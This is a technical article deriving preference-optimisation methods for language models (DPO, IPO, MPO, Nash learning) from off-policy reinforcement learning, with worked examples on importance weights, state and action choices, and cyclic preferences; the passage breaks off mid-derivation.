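# Off-policy reinforcement-learning derivations of preference optimisation for language models

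## Preference training and the problem of learning from another model's responses

Preference optimisation trains language models on comparisons between responses. A person, or sometimes another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then makes the picked response more probable relative to the other. Developers usually do this after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The first widely used methods came from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves behaviour using rewards. Its simplest algorithms assume that a system learns from its own attempts. Preference data often breaks this assumption because an older version of the model, or a different model, wrote the responses. Off-policy reinforcement learning is the theory of how to learn from such data.

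### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each available action, so a language model is a policy over responses. It is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the parameters that training changes. An action can be a single token or the entire response. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many implementations use the entire response, and this choice keeps the first formulas short.

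A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label saying which the judge preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic way to collect pairs, in which the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each prompt and human labellers pick one. The chosen response is $y_w$ (for "winning") and the rejected one $y_l$ ("losing"). Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets are now synthetic, with a strong model judging the outputs of other models. For two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, so neither response in a pair came from the model being trained.

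### From comparisons to a training objective

The standard pipeline first turns comparisons into numerical rewards. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response depends only on a difference in rewards:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of 0 between two responses gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the higher-reward response, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

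Developers then fit a reward model $r_\phi$, usually the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They minimise the negative log-probability of the observed labels over the dataset $\mathcal D$:

$$\mathcal L_R(\phi)=-\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A reward model that scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one has a loss of 0.31 on that pair. If it scores the rejected response one point higher instead, the loss is 1.31. Training on this loss is ordinary supervised classification. Any model or person may have written the two responses, though the fitted rewards will be most reliable on text similar to the training responses.

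The last stage trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from which training began:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence here is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises it. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

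Both parts of the objective are averages over responses $y\sim\pi_\theta$ sampled from the policy being trained. The sampled tokens are discrete, so one cannot simply differentiate through the sampling step. The usual solution has been reinforcement learning, most often with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses from the policy, scores them and updates the policy.

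### The policy gradient and whose samples it needs

The basic method beneath PPO is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. Fix one prompt and leave the KL penalty aside. The expected reward is $J(\theta)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and for any positive function $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, so

$$\nabla J=\sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

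The recipe follows directly: draw a response from the current policy, find the direction in parameter space that makes it more probable, and step that way in proportion to its reward. A negative reward reverses the step. The KL penalty fits in the same formula once $r-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ replaces $r$. (Differentiating the new term also leaves $-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, which is zero because probabilities always sum to one.)

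The factor $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ in the middle expression came out of the calculus, and it is what allows an average over the policy's own samples to stand in for the sum. Now suppose the responses came from a behaviour policy $\mu$, meaning whatever produced the training data. Averaging the same quantity over those responses gives

$$\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This is the gradient of a different function, $\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. If all rewards are positive, its maximum lies where $\pi_\theta$ is proportional to $\mu\cdot r$, the old policy reweighted by reward. Negative rewards are more harmful. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the function then has no upper bound, because it grows without limit as the probability of a single negatively rewarded response approaches zero.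 Sampling from the current policy protects against this, because an improbable response is rarely sampled and so its probability is rarely lowered further. In their experiments with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, test accuracy under naive REINFORCE fell substantially as training moved further from the policy that produced the data.

### Importance sampling in a three-response world

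Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The old policy mostly produced A, and the current policy has learned to favour C.

| Response | Reward | Probability under behaviour policy | Probability under current policy | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| B | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The current policy's true average reward is 0.2×1 + 0.3×2 + 0.5×6 = 3.8. Ten typical samples from the old policy would contain six As, three Bs and one C. Their unweighted average reward is (6 + 6 + 6)/10 = 1.8, which is the old policy's average reward.

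Importance sampling corrects the figure by multiplying each sample by its importance weight, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The six As now contribute 6×⅓×1 = 2, the three Bs 6, and the single C 5×6 = 30. The total is 38, and the average over ten samples is 3.8. The identity behind this is one line long. For any quantity $f$,

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)]=\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(y)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right]$$

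Setting $f=r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ gives an unbiased estimate of the REINFORCE gradient from old data.

The effect on training is worse than the gap between 1.8 and 3.8 suggests. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per response, and a softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. The true gradient is −0.56 for A's score, −0.54 for B's and +1.10 for C's. The unweighted gradient over old samples is +0.24, +0.06 and −0.30. It lowers the best response's score and raises the worst's, because C made up a tenth of the old data while the current policy already produces it half the time. If training continues, the unweighted update settles where the probabilities are proportional to $\mu\cdot r$. That product is 0.6 for all three responses, so each ends up with a probability of one third, and the average reward drops from 3.8 to 3.0.

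The corrected estimate is right on average, but it can be badly wrong on any one batch. In this example, one sample supplied 30 of the 38 points. About 35% of batches of ten will contain no C, and a batch of seven As and three Bs gives a weighted average of 0.83. The problem grows with the length of the response.

A second limit is that no reweighting can recover the reward of a response that the behaviour policy never produces. The identity holds only if $\mu(y\mid x)>0$ for every response with $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)>0$, which is called the support condition. If the old policy had produced A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.3 and C never, the weighted average would be 0.8 whether the reward for C was 6 or minus 600.

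In theory, language models nearly always satisfy the condition, since a softmax gives every token some probability. Sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens break it. Even when the condition holds, a response with a one-in-a-trillion chance will be missing from any real dataset. In practice, learning depends on coverage, which is how well the data includes the responses that a policy would produce. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) warn in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if a fixed dataset contains nothing from the high-reward regions, a learner may have no way of discovering them. They assume adequate coverage, noting that they know of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal result.

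Computing the weight also requires knowing its denominator, $\mu(y\mid x)$. One can calculate this afterwards for responses from an open model, but there may be no usable value for responses written by people or by a closed model that does not expose its probabilities.

### On-policy, off-policy and offline

Training is on-policy when the current policy produced the responses in the data, and off-policy when another policy did. It is offline when the dataset stays fixed during training, and online when new data keeps arriving. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps these two distinctions separate, which is helpful because a system can be off-policy without being offline if it trains on a buffer of its past attempts while collecting new ones.

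The distinction between on-policy and off-policy is less sharp in practice than in the definitions. If training starts from the fine-tuned model that generated the preference pairs, the data is on-policy for exactly one update, after which the policy has changed. PPO has a mild form of the same problem. According to Lambert, practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch before sampling again. The importance weights all equal 1 at the first step and drift afterwards, so PPO clips them to a narrow band around 1 to limit how far a stale batch can move the policy. Most authors still call PPO on-policy because it regularly draws new samples from the current model.

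### Why developers use old data anyway

Generating fresh samples takes a lot of computation because the model must write each response token by token. Rafailov and colleagues count this sampling inside the training loop among the steps that use the most computation in the standard pipeline. Large systems also generate text on some machines while updating parameters on others, so the responses are slightly out of date when they arrive. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) lists this delay among the reasons why policy gradients for language models are routinely off-policy, along with the use of stored past samples and the computation needed to regenerate responses after every update.

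Preference labels add a further expense. Each label applies to two particular texts, so when the policy changes and writes something new, somebody must either pay for another judgement or trust a reward model to extrapolate. Reusing a public dataset of existing pairs costs almost nothing by comparison, and doing so was an explicit aim of the work on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues recognised that this creates a mismatch between the reference policy and the model that generated the data. Where that model was unavailable, they reduced the mismatch by fine-tuning a substitute reference policy on the chosen responses.

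### "RL-free" or off-policy?

DPO trains the policy on preference pairs with a logistic loss, without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues called it "RL-free" and, in the caption to their opening figure, described it as "avoiding reinforcement learning". *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes it as recasting alignment as supervised learning. Yet *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) introduces DPO as "an alternative RL algorithm" and classes it as off-policy. Zhao and colleagues also class the common offline form of preference optimisation as off-policy learning.

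The two camps agree on the loss function but use "reinforcement learning" for different things. One means a procedure, the loop of sampling, scoring and updating, which DPO lacks. The other means the problem of maximising expected reward, and DPO's derivation starts from the KL-penalised objective above, then rearranges its solution until only the policy, the reference policy and the labelled pairs remain. Under either definition, anyone who presents a loss on old pairs as a solution to the reinforcement-learning problem has to show why minimising it should lead to the policy that the objective defines, even though the objective averages over the policy's own responses and the loss averages over responses from another source. Le Roux and colleagues consider DPO well suited to off-policy data but caution that it does not directly maximise expected reward. They note that, with finitely many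 pairs, its objective can improve while the chosen response becomes less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls further.

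## What counts as state, action and reward

Whether a loss on old preference pairs solves a reinforcement-learning problem depends on which part of a pair is treated as the state, which part as the action, and where the reward comes from. Researchers have made these choices in four main ways. The choice determines what the policy controls, and therefore which part of the old data needs correcting.

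In this example, a user asks for a name for a grey cat, and the model always answers "Try Misty", "Try Ash" or "Maybe Pepper". Each word is one token, and each answer finishes with an end token. The training pair consists of "Try Misty" and "Try Ash". Two thirds of judges prefer Misty, including the one who labelled this pair. An older model, the behaviour policy, wrote both responses, and the current policy has since become more likely to suggest Misty. The table shows the probability of each word and the product of those probabilities.

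| Response | Behaviour policy | Current policy | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try Misty | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 | 3 |
| Try Ash | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Maybe Pepper | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.5 |

### The whole response as one action

At the response level, the prompt is the state, the complete response is the action and a single score $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The episode ends after one action, and the learner sees the reward only for the action it chose. This setting is called a contextual bandit. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) frames preference learning as an offline contextual bandit problem.

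A preference pair doesn't fit a bandit problem exactly, because nobody observed a reward for either response. The judge only compared the two, so their rewards depend on an assumption such as the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, two-to-one odds in favour of Misty imply a reward gap of log 2, about 0.69. Only the gap matters, so we can set Misty's reward to 0.69 and Ash's to 0.

The policy determines the probabilities of all three answers, while the prompts and scores come from outside it. Estimating the current policy's average score from the older model's responses therefore requires the weights in the last column, 3 for Misty and 0.5 for Ash. The weights don't help with "Maybe Pepper", which the current policy answers a quarter of the time, and a reward model fitted only to Misty and Ash would have to extrapolate to score it.

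### One token at a time

The alternative is to treat every token as a decision. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, define the token-level decision process as a tuple $(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,f,r,\rho_0)$:

- $\mathcal S$ is the set of states, where a state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far.
- $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions, which is the model's vocabulary.
- $f(s,a)=s\,|\,a$ is the transition, which appends the new token to the text.
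- $r(s,a)$ is the reward for writing token $a$ in state $s$.
- $\rho_0$ is the distribution of prompts, which are the starting states.

Writing "Try Misty" takes three actions: "Try", "Misty" and the end token. After the model writes "Try", the next state is always the prompt followed by "Try", whereas a robot that tries to move forward may slip. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, all the randomness in this process comes from the policy.

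The Bradley-Terry model carries over once the score of a response equals the sum of its token rewards:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t^w,a_t^w)-\sum_t r(s_t^l,a_t^l)\Big)$$

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same assumption, which doesn't determine how the sum is divided among the tokens. Both responses begin with "Try" in the same state, so the reward for that token cancels. The rest of "Try Misty" must receive 0.69 more reward than the rest of "Try Ash", but that difference could come entirely from the word "Misty", entirely from the end token, or partly from each.

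Comparisons can never settle the matter. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state that is zero once the response has ended, and define new rewards

$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

In the sum over a response, the $\Phi$ terms of neighbouring tokens cancel, so the total changes only by $-\Phi(x)$. Both responses share the prompt, so the difference between their totals stays the same. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues call such reward functions equivalent and cite a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy.

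One useful choice of $\Phi$ is the value function, the average reward still to come if the current policy finishes the response. The new reward is then the token's advantage, which is how much better the token is than the policy's average choice in that state. After "Try", the value is 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.55. The advantage of "Misty" is +0.14 and that of "Ash" is −0.55, so the gap between them is still 0.69. Zeng and colleagues prove that, in general, preference probabilities under Bradley-Terry are the same whether one sums rewards or advantages.

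Methods often mix the token and response levels. Standard PPO training learns a reward for whole responses and assigns it only at the end token, but PPO estimates values and makes updates token by token. Rafailov and colleagues call this a contradiction. The KL penalty, unlike the learned reward, splits into per-token terms, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

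Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the token-level process is sequential only in form. The state is just a record of earlier actions, the transitions are deterministic and the reward comes at the end, so the problem amounts to a bandit in which the whole response is a single action. They studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, scores each against the group's average and gives every token in a response the same credit. On grade-school mathematics and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct and incorrect attempts performed about as well as GRPO.

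Those experiments used fresh samples and a correctness checker rather than old preference pairs, but the point about the objective is general. It holds even when rewards arrive partway through a response, because with deterministic transitions the token rewards add up to one number per response. Token-level rewards can still help with learning, because a reward on a particular token shows which decision mattered. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) gives token-wise rewards as the main difference from the bandit view.

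The old data differs from the current policy in two ways here. After "Try", the older model continued with "Misty" 40% of the time and the current policy does so 80% of the time, so correcting only the current token gives a weight of 2. The older model also wrote "Try" 50% of the time, while the current policy does so 75% of the time, so the state is too rare in the data by a factor of 1.5. The full correction is 2 × 1.5 = 3, the same weight as at the response level. For a 500-token response, the full weight is a product of 500 ratios.

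### Choosing between two given responses

Jiang and colleagues include the responses in the state instead of the action, so the state is the prompt and both responses, $(x,y_1,y_2)$. The two possible actions are ranking $y_1$ above $y_2$ and the reverse. The reward for an ordering is the probability that a judge agrees with it. Ranking Misty above Ash has a reward of 2/3, and the opposite ordering has a reward of 1/3.

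A language model doesn't output orderings, so they derive one from its probabilities:

$$\pi^p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,y_1,y_2)=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_1\mid x)+\pi(y_2\mid x)}=\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

The current policy gives Misty probability 0.60 and Ash 0.15, so it ranks Misty first with probability 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. Its expected reward is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. Ranking by coin flip would earn 0.5 on average, and always ranking Misty first would earn 0.67.

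This arrangement removes the slot-machine player's main difficulty, because every label gives the rewards of both actions. If the judge prefers Misty, the ordering that puts Misty first gets a reward of 1 and the opposite ordering gets 0. Jiang and colleagues can therefore set the behaviour policy to one half for each ordering, regardless of which model wrote the texts. The importance weights in the example become 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. No weight can exceed 2, however long the responses are, and the method doesn't need the older model's probabilities. Their algorithm, Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO), builds on this.

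This makes the objective narrower, because the pairs come from a fixed distribution that the policy does not influence. Suppose the current policy gave Misty 0.04 and Ash 0.01 and answered "Maybe Pepper" the other 95% of the time. Its reward on this pair would still be 0.6, because only the ratio between the two probabilities counts. The expected reward therefore measures how well the model ranks other people's texts, not how good its own texts are. Weighting the pairs by how often the current policy would produce them would again require the product of both responses' weights, here 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

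### Playing against a fixed opponent

The remaining formulation keeps the response as the action but makes the reward relative. The policy writes a response $y$, an opponent $\mu$ writes $y'$, and the reward depends on the probability $p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a judge prefers $y$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues take the behaviour policy as the opponent and state the general objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\Big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

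Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$ in the earlier objective, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the identity function, the reward is the average probability that the response is preferred to one sampled from $\mu$. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) starts from this case.

Setting $\Psi$ to the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, recovers the reward-based objective if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Under that model, the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$. Averaging over $y'$ gives $r(x,y)$ minus a term that doesn't depend on $y$, so the best policy is the same as for the KL-penalised reward objective. This equivalence requires Bradley-Terry, but the general objective doesn't.

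The two choices of $\Psi$ give very different rewards for the same improvement. With log-odds, raising the chance of winning from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the reward, about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. With the plain probability, these improvements add 0.01 and 0.17. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider the log-odds incentive potentially undesirable because it puts so much weight on comparisons that a response already wins.

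Maximising even a perfectly accurate Bradley-Terry reward can select a policy that loses to another policy more often than it wins. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2, and allows only policies that give the first response twice the probability of the second. Mixing the first two in that ratio earns an average reward of 0.73, while always giving the third earns 0.69, so the mixture maximises reward. But judges prefer the third response to the mixture in 50 out of 99 comparisons. The margin is tiny and the restriction is artificial, though a strong KL penalty can restrict policies in a similar but softer way.

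Old data is a problem only for the policy's response, because the opponent's responses already come from $\mu$, as the objective requires. The policy's response should come from $\pi$. If it comes from the dataset instead, it needs the same weight as at the response level.

| Formulation | What the policy controls | Taken as given | Bradley-Terry assumed? | Where old data needs correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
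| Whole response | Distribution over responses | Prompts and scores | Yes, to turn labels into scores | One weight per response |
| Token by token | Next token, and so which states occur | Prompts, transitions and token rewards | Yes, for summed token rewards | Ratios for all tokens in the response |
| Choice between two responses | Probability of each ordering | Prompts, pairs and preference probabilities | No | Nowhere within a pair, only in the mix of pairs |
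| Fixed opponent | Distribution over responses | Prompts, opponent and preference probabilities | Only for the match with the reward objective | One weight for the policy's response |

### When preferences form a cycle

The Bradley-Terry column matters most when preferences are intransitive. Suppose one judge ranks the names Misty, Ash, Pepper; a second ranks them Ash, Pepper, Misty; and a third ranks them Pepper, Misty, Ash. Two of the three judges prefer Misty to Ash, two prefer Ash to Pepper, and two prefer Pepper to Misty. Munos and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that a group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does.

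No scalar reward can reproduce this pattern. If the higher-scoring response wins the majority, the reward for Misty must exceed that for Ash, which must exceed that for Pepper, which must exceed that for Misty, and this is impossible. Splitting the score into token rewards doesn't help, since they still add up to one number per response. A pairwise reward can reproduce the pattern because it assigns a separate probability to each pair, so all three can be 2/3.

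The choice formulation can therefore represent a cycle in its rewards, but a language model cannot follow the whole cycle. The model's ranking probabilities have the Bradley-Terry form, with $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ as the score, so it cannot make Misty more probable than Ash, Ash more probable than Pepper and Pepper more probable than Misty all at once. If the three pairs come up equally often, deciding each pair separately could earn an average reward of 2/3, but no language model can earn more than 5/9.

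Against a fixed opponent, each response does end up with a single number, its average chance of winning. That number depends on the opponent. The older model answers "Maybe Pepper" half the time, and Ash does well against Pepper:

| Response | Chance of beating the older model | Chance of beating the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Try Misty | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Try Ash | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Maybe Pepper | 0.48 | 0.58 |

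Ash is the best reply to the older model and the worst reply to the current policy, although the judges' opinions are the same in both columns.

A fitted reward model also depends, less visibly, on the policy that generated its training pairs. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards reproduce each response's average chance of winning against that policy. If the true preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the rewards change with the policy. Fitted to many pairs from the older model, they would rank Ash highest and put the chance that a judge prefers Misty to Ash at about 42%, when the true chance is 67%. Fitted to pairs from the current policy, they would rank Pepper highest. Importance weights on the policy's responses cannot correct this, because the error is already in the reward.

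How often cycles occur is less clear. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority preferences if and only if there is no cycle. They also show that, with at least three labellers whose rankings are random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. This near-certainty comes from the enormous number of triples among many responses, since any one triple is unlikely to form a cycle. With three labellers, three responses and equally likely rankings, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations give a cycle, which is under 6%. Real labellers' rankings are also not random, because labellers tend to agree when one answer is plainly wrong. For direct evidence, *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that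 observed intransitive patterns in human preference data.

The Bradley-Terry model can also fail when preferences contain no cycle. If two thirds of judges prefer Misty to Ash and two thirds prefer Ash to Pepper, the model multiplies the two 2:1 odds to get 4:1, which implies that 80% prefer Misty to Pepper. If the real figure is 60%, scalar scores can still predict the majority preference for every pair, but they cannot match all three probabilities under this model.

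Where a cycle does exist, a fixed opponent makes the answer depend on an arbitrary choice. Munos and colleagues avoid this by looking for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a judge prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. For the three cat names it is to give each with probability one third, which wins exactly half the time against anything. The method gives up much of the economy of old pairs, however. Both policies change during training, so Munos and colleagues sample new responses from each and train a separate model to predict which one a judge would prefer.

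## How a KL penalty removes the need for importance weights

Importance weights correct an average taken over responses from a policy other than the one being trained. The KL-penalised objective removes the need for them because there is a formula for the policy that maximises it. The formula gives an equation that holds for each response separately, so one can test it on a response from any source. DPO trains a language model to satisfy this equation on preference pairs.

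### A formula for the best policy

Fix a prompt $x$ and a reward function $r$. The objective for a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Now define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

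Taking logarithms of this definition gives $r=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting that for $r$ in the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the objective's maximum.

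We can apply the formula to the cat names from the previous section. Suppose the judges' preferences now follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward of log 2 (0.693) for Misty and 0 for both Ash and Pepper. Let $\beta=0.5$, and let the reference policy differ from the older model that generated the training pairs.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | Optimal policy |
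|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try Misty | 0.693 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Try Ash | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| Maybe Pepper | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.375 |

The products sum to $Z=1.6$, and dividing each by 1.6 gives the last column. A smaller $\beta$ would shift more probability to Misty. No value of $\beta$ gives any probability to a response that the reference never produces.

This solution was known long before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation.

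### From the policy back to the reward

DPO avoids the sum by reading the formula in the other direction. Instead of computing a policy from a reward, it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The KL penalty makes this inversion possible by making the log-ratio of every response reflect its reward. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-reward response, and you couldn't tell from it whether the second-best response was nearly as good or terrible.

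The troublesome term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward. It therefore cancels within a pair:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

Everything on the right is now a probability that a language model can compute for a given text. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and minimising the negative log-probability of the labels gives the DPO loss. Write $m_\theta$ for the log-ratio margin, the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

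$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta)\big],\qquad m_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

This is the reward-model loss from the standard pipeline with $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ in place of $r_\phi$. Rafailov and colleagues call this replacement the implicit reward. They prove, under mild assumptions, that it can still represent any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward could. Among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, the implicit reward is the one for which $Z(x)=1$. For the optimal policy above, the implicit rewards are 0.458, −0.235 and −0.235, which are the original rewards minus 0.235.

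The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the reference policy is fixed, so the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A gradient step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ scales this step. It is the probability that the implicit rewards give to the wrong ordering, so pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues call this factor an importance weight, but it is not one in the off-policy sense because it contains no behaviour-policy probability. In their experiments, removing the factor could cause the language model to degenerate.

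### One pair in numbers

The policy equals the reference when training starts, so both log-ratios are 0 for the pair in which a judge preferred Misty to Ash. The margin is therefore 0, and the predicted preference is 50%. The loss is 0.693, and the factor in front of the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Suppose training then reaches the current policy from the earlier table, which gives Misty 0.60, Ash 0.15 and Pepper 0.25. The log-ratios are log(0.60/0.2) = 1.099 for Misty and log(0.15/0.2) = −0.288 for Ash. The margin is 1.386, and half of that is 0.693, which gives a predicted preference of 67%. The loss has fallen to 0.405 and the gradient factor to 0.5 × ⅓ = 0.17.

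If this were the only label, the gradient would never reach zero and the margin would keep growing. With labels from many judges, a third favour Ash. The two thirds that favour Misty each pull with strength ⅓, while the third that favour Ash each pull the other way with strength ⅔. Multiplying strength by share gives 2/9 for both sides, so the pulls balance and training on this pair stops.

### Why old pairs can be enough

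The same balance explains why DPO has no importance weights. Let $d(y_1,y_2)$ be how often a pair appears in the data and $p^*$ the true chance that a judge prefers $y_1$. Averaging the gradient over the two possible labels gives the pair's contribution:

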